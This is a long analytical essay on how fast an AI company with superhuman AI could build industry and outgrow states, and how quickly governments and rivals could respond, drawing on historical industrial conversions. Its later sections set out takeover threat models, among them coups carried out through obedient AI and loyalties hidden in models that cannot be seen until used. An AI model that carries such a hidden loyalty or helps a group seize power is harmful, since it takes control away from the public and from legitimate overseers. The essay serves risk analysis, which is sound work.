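The time estimates below run from the purchase of an old fab, the start of construction or the start of serious work on a new supply chain. They assume that suppliers and governments cooperate, except in the last row, where the company has to replace the suppliers.

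| Goal | Time based on past projects | With superhuman AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own an equipped fab | 1 to 2 years to buy and convert an old one; 2 to 3 years to build an advanced one | About 21 months for a new advanced fab, at best |
| Run an advanced fab at a competitive yield | 3.5 to 6 years with a licensed process | About 27 months, at best |
| Reproduce the supply chain | At least 10 to 15 years | Anything from months to many years |

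An AI company could almost certainly buy a fab, because older ones come up for sale. In June 2021, Texas Instruments agreed to buy one in Lehi, Utah, from Micron for $900 million, and it was making its own chips there by the end of 2022. An AI company could afford many such fabs, and they could make the older kinds of chip that robots need. An advanced fab would be much harder to buy. TSMC and Samsung have no reason to sell theirs, and the US government has owned about a tenth of Intel since 2025, so an AI company that wanted to buy Intel would have to negotiate with the government as both regulator and shareholder.

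It is less certain that an AI company could match experienced chipmakers' yields. An encouraging example is GlobalFoundries, which licensed Samsung's 14-nanometre process in 2014, installed it in an existing fab in New York State and was supplying AMD in volume about two years later. But GlobalFoundries was already an experienced chipmaker, and in 2018 it stopped developing its own 7-nanometre process because of the cost. A newcomer that licenses one generation of technology still has to license or develop the next.

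The upper estimate of six years allows about three years to build and equip a fab and another three to fix its process. Samsung's trouble with 3-nanometre yields suggests the fixes might take that long. Superhuman AI might save much of that time if the causes of bad chips are already visible in the fab's sensor data and people are just slow to find them. It would save less if engineers need new experiments, because each batch of wafers takes months.

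Reproducing the supply chain is a much larger job. Chipmakers first used EUV in volume production around 2019, about 13 years after ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006. China's attempt to copy the machines will have taken about a decade if it succeeds by 2030. Neither period includes the time needed to replace thousands of other suppliers.

An AI company might not have to copy ASML's existing design in full. Musk has praised free-electron lasers as a light source for lithography, and an AI that could out-think ASML's engineers might find a simpler machine that needed fewer specialised parts. Kokotajlo's estimate of under six months would probably require a simpler design like this. Testing is the obstacle to any new design. Terafab is starting with ordinary EUV machines because an untried light source could require changes to the masks, the photoresist and much of Intel's process.

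The company would need its own supply chain only if it expected its suppliers to cut it off for a long time. To get through a cutoff of a few years, it could stockpile chips and spare parts while suppliers were still willing to sell.

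## What past conversions of industry show

Tesla's part in Terafab has a precedent. In 1941 another carmaker, Ford, set out to mass-produce bombers in a new factory at Willow Run, Michigan. Ford's project was part of the wartime conversion to which AI 2027 compares its robot economy. Records of that conversion are detailed enough to show how fast it went and what held it back.

### American aircraft, 1940 to 1944

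*The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces, gives aircraft output by year. Weight is a better measure of output than the number of planes, because the planes became much larger.

| Year | US military aircraft | Weight, with spare parts (thousand tonnes) | Doubling time of weight since the year before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1940 | 6,086 | 11 | – |
| 1941 | 19,433 | 41 | 6 months |
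| 1942 | 47,836 | 143 | 7 months |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 344 | 9 months |
| 1944 | 96,318 | 499 | 22 months |

In 1939 Britain made almost four times as many aircraft as the United States, but by 1942 the United States made twice as many as Britain. Growth slowed in 1944 partly because the armed forces cut their orders.

For two years, aircraft output doubled faster than Binder's automated economy would. But the aircraft industry was tiny before the war, with output worth about 3.5% of the car industry's. US manufacturing output as a whole roughly tripled between 1938 and 1943, doubling about every three years. Aircraft makers grew so fast because they could draw people, metal and machines from a much larger economy.

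Some of those resources were idle. About one American worker in seven had no job in 1940, and carmakers had spare factories after the government stopped civilian car production in early 1942. By 1940 Britain and France had already ordered more than 6,000 American planes and paid for some of the factory space to build them, which by one estimate saved a year. The US government then paid for most of the expansion.

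Existing machinery helped less than one might expect. When Ford prepared to make aircraft engines, it had only a tenth of the tools it needed. The car industry still built more than half of the country's aircraft engines, but Ford, Goodyear and a division of General Motors together delivered only about 8% of the complete planes. Established aircraft companies built most of the rest.

Output by weight rose 45-fold between 1940 and 1944, while the workforce grew perhaps 16-fold, so output per worker nearly tripled. *The Production Record* credits new techniques above everything else, but on these figures the extra workers contributed more. The two effects are hard to separate because assembly lines let companies use inexperienced workers. Pressure to fill orders may also have raised output per worker. *Learning By Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) found that plants became more productive in response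 to government orders, especially if they were already using their workers and machines heavily.

### One shortage after another

Machine tools were scarce until the end of 1942. A bomber plant in Omaha was supposed to be fully equipped by 1 January 1942 but had only half its tools by that date. Aluminium was the next problem until the summer of 1943, when a national rationing system and better ways of working the metal eased the shortage. After that, companies worried about skilled workers.

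Airframe companies were short of managers throughout the expansion. The five leading companies averaged 3,500 employees at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 five years later. In March 1943 the head of the Aircraft Production Board blamed poor management for late deliveries, while the Army Air Forces blamed a lack of materials.

Superhuman software would have helped most with management. It might also have prevented part of the aluminium shortage, which began with estimates of demand that were far too low. It would have done less to increase the supply of machine tools, because the small industry that made them could not expand quickly.

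Even in an emergency, new aircraft designs took years to reach large-scale production. Planes begun before 1939, excluding the much-delayed B-17, took an average of about four and a quarter years from the start of design to the 500th plane. Later planes averaged three years, and the fastest, the P-51 fighter, took two.

Counts of finished planes also overstate how many could fly. Money for spare parts came late, and by the summer of 1941 the Air Corps was using about a fifth of its new planes to keep the others flying.

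### Willow Run

In January 1941 Ford's production chief, Charles Sorensen, visited Consolidated, which had designed the B-24 bomber. Sherman writes in the Belleville Area Independent that Sorensen spent the night in his hotel room planning a factory that would finish a bomber every hour instead of one a day.

Builders broke ground at Willow Run in April 1941, and the first bomber flew from the airfield 17 months later, in September 1942, according to Mac's Motor City Garage's *Inside the Ford Willow Run Bomber Plant*. The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti’s oldest claim to fame* puts the gap at 14 months. Output then rose slowly. Ford completed only 56 bombers in 1942 and 37 in January 1943, according to SlashGear's *Which Planes Did Ford Make During WW2*. It reached Sorensen's target in April 1944, when the plant made 453 planes in 468 working hours, according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run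 Bomber Plant*.

Full output therefore took three years from ground-breaking, more than half of it after the first plane. Early in the build-up, Time's *Production Fact Fancy* had estimated that carmakers would need a year to 18 months to build new plants and reach quantity production of aircraft parts and engines, which were easier to make than whole bombers.

Much of the trouble came from missing information. Ford's engineers found drawings for only about 80% of the plane, some of them inconsistent, because experienced aircraft workers had known the remaining details from memory. The engineers turned 7,500 drawings into more than 20,000 that newcomers could follow. The Army also made eight sets of design changes between September 1940 and December 1941. Ford's methods depended on a fixed design, so each change meant expensive work on the assembly line.

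Ford also kept losing workers. Its president told senators in February 1943 that more than 10,000 people had left since the previous summer, half of them for the armed forces, according to the Northern Advocate's *Delay In Willow Run Production* (1943). The plant employed 30,000 at the time. It was almost an hour's drive from Detroit, petrol and tyres were rationed, and there was little housing nearby.

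An AI could have redrawn the plane in days, and robots would not have needed housing. It is less clear how much AI would have shortened the process of learning to build the plane. The War Department had tried since 1927 to get approval for "educational orders", production contracts that would give manufacturers practice making military goods. Another part of the official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, explains that surveying a factory could not show whether it would deliver an unfamiliar product on time.

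By 1944 the output of Ford's Willow Run plant, measured by weight, equaled more than half of Germany's entire aircraft production, but this gave Ford no power over the United States. The government was the only customer and came to own the plant, along with about 90% of the country's aircraft-making capacity. When the government wanted the larger B-29 instead, it cut its order for B-24s just as Ford was planning to speed up production again.

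The case is therefore a better guide to what a state, or a company with state help, could do with AI than to what a company could do alone. A company acting alone could not close the car industry or ration aluminium.

### The East India Company

A trading company once overpowered several states. Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia, and for 150 years it kept few soldiers beyond guards for its trading posts. In 1757, at Plassey, about 3,000 of its troops defeated the far larger army of the ruler of Bengal. One of the ruler's commanders, Mir Jafar, held back his men in return for the throne. In 1765, after the Company won another victory, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces, which had more people than Britain.

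Robert Clive, the victor of Plassey, expected these taxes to leave a surplus of £1.65 million a year, about a sixth of the British government's revenue. The Company relied on the landholders and officials who already collected the taxes, so it did not have to build an economy to get this money. It recruited Indian soldiers in a region where many men already fought for a living. Taxes from the land it took paid for more soldiers, who then took more land. Its army grew from about 3,000 men in 1750 to 26,000 in 1763, doubling roughly every four years. By 1803 it had some 260,000 men, twice as many as the British Army.

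This growth was self-reinforcing, as an industrial explosion would be, but it used strength that other people had built. The closest modern equivalent is a company that uses its AI to gain control of an existing state's police and army, which is the route Cotra describes for avoiding conversion. Judging by Plassey, this route can be fast and can begin with very few people.

Parliament took control of the Company in steps.

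| Year | What Parliament did |
| --- | --- |
| 1767 | Made the Company pay the government £400,000 a year |
| 1773 | Lent it £1.4 million, limited its dividends and created a governor-general with a council |
| 1784 | Gave a government board control over its political and military decisions |
| 1813 | Ended its monopoly on trade with India, except in tea |
| 1833 | Ended its trading business but left it governing India |
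| 1858 | Transferred its territory and army to the Crown |

Parliament was able to set terms for the East India Company in 1773 because the Company needed money. War costs and a famine in Bengal had used up the surplus that Clive expected, and the Company was close to bankruptcy. Later, its charter came up for renewal every 20 years, which gave Parliament further opportunities to set new terms.

Reform was slow partly because powerful people profited from the Company. Many members of Parliament owned its shares, and the government relied on its payments. In 1783 a bill to put the Company under government commissioners passed the House of Commons, but George III had it defeated in the House of Lords and then dismissed the ministers behind it. The government finally took over after a rebellion in 1857 that began when soldiers in the Company's Bengal army turned on their officers. A company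 with robot soldiers would not face a mutiny as long as its AI stayed loyal.

The century between Plassey and the takeover is weak evidence about how long a state would need to stop a company that threatened it. The Company conquered Indian states and never challenged Britain, where its directors, shareholders and much of its money were. Britain gained from the conquests, so it had little reason to hurry. News also took around six months to reach London from India, so governors could start a war before anyone there knew.

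### Britain's lead and how others copied it

The Industrial Revolution is the main historical example of one country pulling ahead through better production. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* raises the possibility that AI will cause a second "Great Divergence", historians' name for the gap that opened between industrial countries and the rest.

The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated in 1982 that Britain made 1.9% of the world's manufactured goods in 1750, 9.5% in 1830 and 22.9% in 1880. The United States had overtaken it by 1900, and Britain's share fell to 13.6% by 1913. By these estimates, Britain, the first country to industrialize, never reached a quarter of world manufacturing, let alone Davidson's threshold of half of world output.

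Britain tried to keep its methods at home. From 1719 to 1824 it banned skilled workers from emigrating, and from 1774 to 1843 it restricted exports of textile machinery. People got around both rules. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771, and Johann Gottfried Brügelmann had a copy running near Düsseldorf by about 1784, with the help of smuggled knowledge. Samuel Slater, who had worked in an English mill, memorized the design, sailed to America in 1789, and had machines spinning in Rhode Island by the end of 1790.

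Copying therefore took 13 to 19 years. British mills were doubling the cotton they used about every nine years, from 2.5 million pounds in 1760 to 22 million in 1787, so the British industry had time to grow only three- or fourfold, or one and a half to two doublings, before it was copied. If the number of robots doubled every year, a rival would have to copy them within two years to do as well as Brügelmann and Slater did.

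That comparison bears on Davidson's dispute with Kokotajlo over diffusion. Nobody could memorise the design of an advanced chip or a large AI model as Slater memorised a spinning frame, but a thief could copy the files in hours. Making the machines takes longer. Slater had help from a skilled local family of ironworkers, and a rival copying a robot would need equally capable suppliers.

### Waiting for the right factory

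A new technology can also spread slowly without bans. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David examined why American factories gained so little from electricity at first. Public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power in 1899 and didn't supply half until around 1920.

In an older factory, a single steam engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion to each machine. Owners placed the machines that needed the most power near the engine and put workshops on several floors to keep the shafts short. Many who bought electric motors used them to turn the same shafts, which saved little. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Builders could then put up lighter, single-storey factories and arrange machines in the order of the work. A fault in one shaft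 also no longer stopped a whole department.

Owners had good reason to wait, because their old buildings still worked and few architects or engineers knew how to design the new kind. Productivity growth in US manufacturing finally jumped in the 1920s, and David linked about half of the acceleration to the spread of electric motors. The White House describes a similar lag for computers, with investments from the 1970s and 1980s producing many of the gains of the 1990s.

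Forty years is probably far too long an estimate of the delay for a company with superhuman AI. David found that new and fast-growing industries adopted electricity first because they were building new factories anyway, as an AI company would be. AI could also supply the missing designers. But the company would still have to learn which layouts work in factories without people, partly by running real ones.

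### Electric cars in China

The growth of China's electric-car industry is one of the fastest recent industrial expansions in peacetime. The figures in the table come from the Chinese carmakers' association and include plug-in hybrids.

| Year | Vehicles made | Doubling time since the year before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 1.37 million | – |
| 2021 | 3.55 million | 9 months |
| 2022 | 7.06 million | 12 months |
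| 2023 | 9.59 million | 27 months |
| 2024 | 12.89 million | 28 months |
| 2025 | 16.63 million | 33 months |

Growth was very fast for two years and then slowed, much as it did for American aircraft, and again it came largely from converting an existing industry. China's total output of motor vehicles, including petrol ones, rose by only about 24% between 2020 and 2024, a pace at which output would double in 13 years. The boom also followed more than a decade of government subsidies. Solar panels grew almost as fast, with Chinese output doubling about every 18 months from 2020 to 2023 before a glut slowed growth. China's chip effort has also had state money, but it has grown far more slowly without the best lithography machines.

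BYD, the largest Chinese maker of electric cars, is a closer match for a single ambitious company. It began as a battery maker in 1995, bought a small carmaker in 2003, and now makes its own batteries and many of its own chips. Its vehicle sales rose from about 427,000 in 2020 to 4.27 million in 2024, doubling every 14 or 15 months. Its workforce grew from about 224,000 to 969,000 over the same period.

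Vehicles per employee therefore rose 2.3-fold, while the number of employees rose 4.3-fold. This comparison is rough because many of BYD's workers make electronics. As in wartime America, hiring contributed more than productivity. A company wanting to grow like BYD without hiring hundreds of thousands of people would need robots that could do their jobs from the start. BYD had also spent 17 years in the car business before its fast growth began.

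### The cases compared

| Case | Starting advantage | Time to large scale | Who responded, and how soon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US aircraft | Huge car industry, idle workers, government money | 4 years to multiply output by weight 45-fold; 3 years for Willow Run | Germany and Japan were already at war; they raised aircraft numbers about 2.6-fold and 3.2-fold from 1942 to 1944 |
| East India Company | Trained troops, credit, local allies | 8 years from Plassey to the taxes of Bengal | Parliament demanded money after 2 more years, regulated after 8 and took full control after 93 |
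| British industry | New machines, cheap coal | 27 years for cotton use to grow ninefold | Foreign copies of Arkwright's mill after 13 to 19 years; the United States overtook Britain in manufacturing after about a century |
| Factory electrification | Better motors | About 40 years to supply half of factory power | No contest, since makers sold motors to anyone |
| Chinese electric cars | Large car and battery industries, subsidies | 4 years to multiply output ninefold | The United States and the European Union sharply raised tariffs in 2024, about 4 years into the boom |

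Five cases are too few to give a typical delay, and people choosing cases in hindsight tend to pick conversions that worked. One failure was the Chinese government's attempt in 1958 to double steel output in a single year, partly with backyard furnaces. It announced 11 million tonnes, of which about 3 million were unusable. Including more failures like this would make conversion look slower and less certain.

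All five cases also depended on human labour, and it is hard to say which way that biases a comparison with robots. Workers quit Willow Run and soldiers mutinied in Bengal, which robots would not have done. But people could already use their hands and could learn a new job in weeks, while robots would have to be manufactured first.

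## How long governments and rivals take to respond

Parliament took a century to bring the East India Company fully under government control, and foreign manufacturers took 13 to 19 years to copy Arkwright's mill. AI companies now match one another's models within months, and in June 2026 the US government restricted a new model within days of its release.

### How long a lead in AI lasts

Epoch AI's index of AI models combines more than 50 tests, and its record of which model led goes back to March 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for the first 352 days. From February 2024 through June 2026, 17 models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks.

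A company can lead for longer than any one of its models. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days in late 2024 before OpenAI's o1 replaced it and led for another 98, so the company stayed in front for more than six months. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. A typical company's lead is therefore probably longer than seven weeks. Judging by Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI held the longest company lead since GPT-4's, about seven months from April to November 2025.

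Models that anyone can download and run have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. They scored 8 points lower on average, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Catching up with the current leader could therefore take longer than four months. Using a different index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found in June that the open model GLM-5.2 matched the score a closed model had reached 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

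Epoch AI reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 (the range is four to 14). Theft could shorten that gap. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing the files of American models. If so, it has better access to them than the US government does.

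These measurements can miss a lead that a company keeps private. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which its partners were using to find software flaws before any public release. Epoch AI's list of leaders had no score for that model and still had GPT-5.5 Pro on top in early July. Yet on 10 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) had already put Fable 5, the first public model of the same class, nearly 5 points ahead of any other developer's best. By November the leading models were close together again.

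### Whether automated research would stretch a lead

Suppose a company four months ahead of its nearest rival automates AI research and speeds up its progress tenfold. When the rival automates its own research four months later, the leader is 40 months of ordinary progress ahead. But the rival now also moves ten times as fast, so it reaches the leader's present position in another four months. The gap in capability has grown tenfold, but the lead is still four months.

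The lead will last longer only if something slows the rival down. Forethought suggests that a leader with better algorithms could buy up most of the computing power, because it could get more out of each chip and its demonstrations would attract more investment. If research speed were proportional to computing power, and the rival ended up with a third of what it would otherwise have had, work that would have taken it four months would take twelve. Research probably depends less on chips than that, so the effect would be smaller. Large developers have also signed multi-year contracts for computing power, so a leader could not easily buy up a rival's supply.

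Leads showed little sign of lengthening by the summer of 2026. The top score on Epoch AI's index had risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, though *The Epoch Brief* for 1 June reported that the gap between open and closed models had widened slightly since October 2025. These trends are weak evidence about fully automated research, because no company had it.

A rival that catches up with the leading company only partly protects the state. It would prevent the leader from outgrowing every other business, but the two companies together could still outgrow the state. The government benefits mainly from having a second supplier, which makes it easier to act against the leader.

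### Orders that take days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 in early June 2026. InfoQ (2026) cites reports that Amazon's security team then told the White House about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that the weakness was minor and that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic still complied the same day, cutting off every customer because it had no reliable way to check nationality.

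Officials could act this fast because they already had the legal power. The government did not publish the order, but according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, it most likely relied on a 2018 export law. That law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence, which the department has often done for chip sales to China. Using this power to keep an AI model from every foreigner was unprecedented. It was also a sharp change of policy, since an executive order earlier that month had praised the removal of constraints on AI developers.

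The government responded more slowly than the dates suggest. According to 9to5Mac, Axios reported that the administration had already tried and failed to stop the release. Officials also acted on a warning from another company, whereas a company that kept its best AI to itself would have no customers to discover such problems. An order about who may use a model also does much less to stop the company from running it on its own computers to manage its own factories.

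The US export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 lasted 18 days. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

Companies can also fight government action in court. In February the Department of War labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which limits the use of its products by military agencies and defence contractors. The label came after Anthropic refused to give the department full access to its models because it objected to terms that would have allowed mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reports that the court battle over the label was still unresolved in June. Courts can sometimes undo emergency action quickly. President Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean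 War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later.

### Laws that take years

| What prompted action | First steps | Binding effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic refuses the US military full access | Department of War applies its label, February 2026 | Limits on agencies and contractors; in dispute in June |
| Amazon reports a way around Fable 5's safeguards | Commerce Department issues an export order, 12 June 2026 | Same day, until 30 June |
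| Fear of AI catastrophes, in California | Legislators introduce a bill in February 2024; the governor vetoes it and signs another in September 2025 | January 2026 |
| The same fear, in New York | Legislators introduce a bill in March 2025; the governor signs it in December | January 2027 |
| Risky uses of AI, then the arrival of ChatGPT, in the EU | European Commission proposes a law in April 2021; legislators add rules for general-purpose models | Duties for those models from August 2025; power to fine from August 2026 |
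| Broad concern about powerful AI, in the United States | White House and AI companies agree an accord, 29 September 2026 | None; the accord is voluntary |

California and New York each took almost two years to get from the first bill to the start of the rules, and the EU took more than four. California's law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents (Tam, *United States*). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. None of these laws limits how many factories or robots a company can own. They could still help officials notice a problem sooner, because California also requires developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of AI.

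The EU can go further and make a developer withdraw a model from the European market. This would hurt a company that still needed customers to pay for its expansion, but would have less effect on one that used its AI mainly to run its own industry.

The federal government has moved more slowly. When it announced the September accord, the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). Members of Congress had by then introduced dozens of AI bills. In late November, House Republicans still hoped to pass one of these, which dated from the summer, before the new Congress met on 3 January 2027. The bill would give a federal centre $100 million a year to develop and test safety rules and monitor the industry, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы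 в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

Pressure from voters may speed up the US government's response. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to join them.

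Wiblin expects this to be hard at the current level of public concern. He thinks Congress could still pass measures both parties like, or attach AI rules to bills it has to pass anyway. Committees can also start investigations in January without the president's approval. Officials can use an investigation to learn what a company is doing, but not to stop it from building factories.

### Response time against conversion delay

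Estimates of the conversion delay range from three months, in Kokotajlo's nanotechnology scenario, to roughly five years, for a company whose number of robots doubles every year at first and then faster. The table compares three delays in that range with three response times: four months for a rival to catch up, one month for an emergency order and two years for a new law.

| Conversion takes | Rival four months behind | Order under existing law | New law |
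| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | Too late | In time if officials notice within 2 months | Too late |
| 1 year | In time, unless the leader can slow it down | In time if officials notice within 11 months | Too late |
| 5 years | In time | In time if officials notice within 4 years and 11 months | In time if officials notice within 3 years |

The delay argument is strong if conversion takes several years, because even a slow legislature has time to act. If it takes a year, the government has to use powers it already has. If it takes three months, officials must watch the company from the start and be ready to act on uncertain evidence.

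Officials can also easily notice fast growth too late. Suppose the company's industry has to grow 100-fold to match the state's. At a steady growth rate, it is only a tenth of its final size halfway through. Officials who notice at that point have two and a half years left if conversion takes five years, six months if it takes one year, and about six weeks if it takes three months. An emergency order could meet all three deadlines, but a law that takes two years to pass could meet only the first.

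The real deadline would come somewhat earlier, because the government has to act while the company is still too weak to resist. The action also has to last. An 18-day restriction might delay a company by only 18 days, and even Texas's freeze on data centre permits ended after eight weeks. To stop a company permanently, a government would probably have to break it up, take control of it or keep inspectors inside it. Anthropic obeyed quickly in June, but that is weak evidence that a much stronger company would accept any of these measures.

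### Why a government might notice and do nothing

A government may be unwilling to restrict a company whose AI it needs. By June, Mythos had found 23,019 software flaws, 6,202 of them serious, according to InfoQ. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws that month, more than three and a half times the record before Mythos. Losing access to AI leaves governments and companies that rely on it to find and fix such flaws more exposed to attack. After the June order, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote that the administration wanted Fable 5 back in general release "as soon as possible". Officials let selected government organisations use Mythos 5 again four days before lifting the restriction.

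The government can reduce this dependence by switching suppliers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. The government could run an open model on its own computers, where no company could switch it off, and accept being a few months behind. This would work much worse during a software intelligence explosion, particularly if an attacker had the better AI.

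A state might also want the growth. Governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and Binder thinks this has helped keep governments accountable. He warns that full automation could make every state a "petrostate", able to ignore its people because its money doesn't come from them. If that money came from one company, the government would have a strong reason to protect the company, whatever voters wanted. According to Wiblin, four in five Americans want AI safety rules even if they slow development, but the federal government has passed no binding ones.

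Oil also provides a counterexample, since Iraq and Venezuela both depended heavily on oil money in the 1970s and still nationalised the foreign companies that produced the oil. An oil field cannot move to another country, and neither can a large factory. A government that depends on a company's revenue may therefore decide to take the company over. This would be harder if the factories could run only on software the company controlled.

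Competition between states is another reason for governments to help the company. If an automated economy doubled every year, a seven-month head start would give the United States about 50% more output than China at any given time. Officials who believed this might speed up permits and provide land and power. They might also put off awkward questions about control, as Parliament did with the East India Company.

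State help usually comes with conditions, though. The US government ended up owning most of its wartime aircraft industry, and it could ask for ownership, inspectors or a veto over exports in return for helping an AI company. The dispute over military access suggests that officials will fight a company whose products they want if they dislike its terms. It also shows a different danger, because the state was asking for more power and the company was refusing to help with surveillance and weapons.

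### Power without factories

A company that gained control of the state's institutions or armed forces would not need much industry of its own. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize power with far fewer supporters than past coups needed. Plotters have had to win over many soldiers and officials, who can refuse to fire or to process orders. If AI systems replaced these people and obeyed only a few leaders, plotters would no longer need their cooperation.

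Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry that leaders could openly make AI loyal to themselves, that developers could hide such a loyalty in systems they sell, and that a few people with exclusive access to the most capable AI could use it to plan and carry out a coup. A head of state could use any of these methods, with or without a company's help, so a government that takes over a dangerous company does not necessarily remove the danger.

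Industrial growth would then come after the seizure of power. Forethought suggests that after a coup, the group behind it could use obedient AI to automate the government and much of the economy. Because the group would already control the state, it would no longer matter how soon a company could outproduce that state.

Seizing power through a state's own AI systems takes time, because the state must first hand over a large part of its military or administration to AI, and it decides how quickly to do that. It can buy from several suppliers, let outsiders test the systems and keep some forces under human control. But a government racing a foreign rival may skip these precautions, or may find that only one supplier's AI is good enough.

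Officials would also have trouble knowing when to respond. Satellites can photograph a new factory and inspectors can count the robots that leave it, but a hidden loyalty in a model might have no visible effect until someone used it. Testing therefore has to happen before the system goes into service, while the state can still refuse to buy it.
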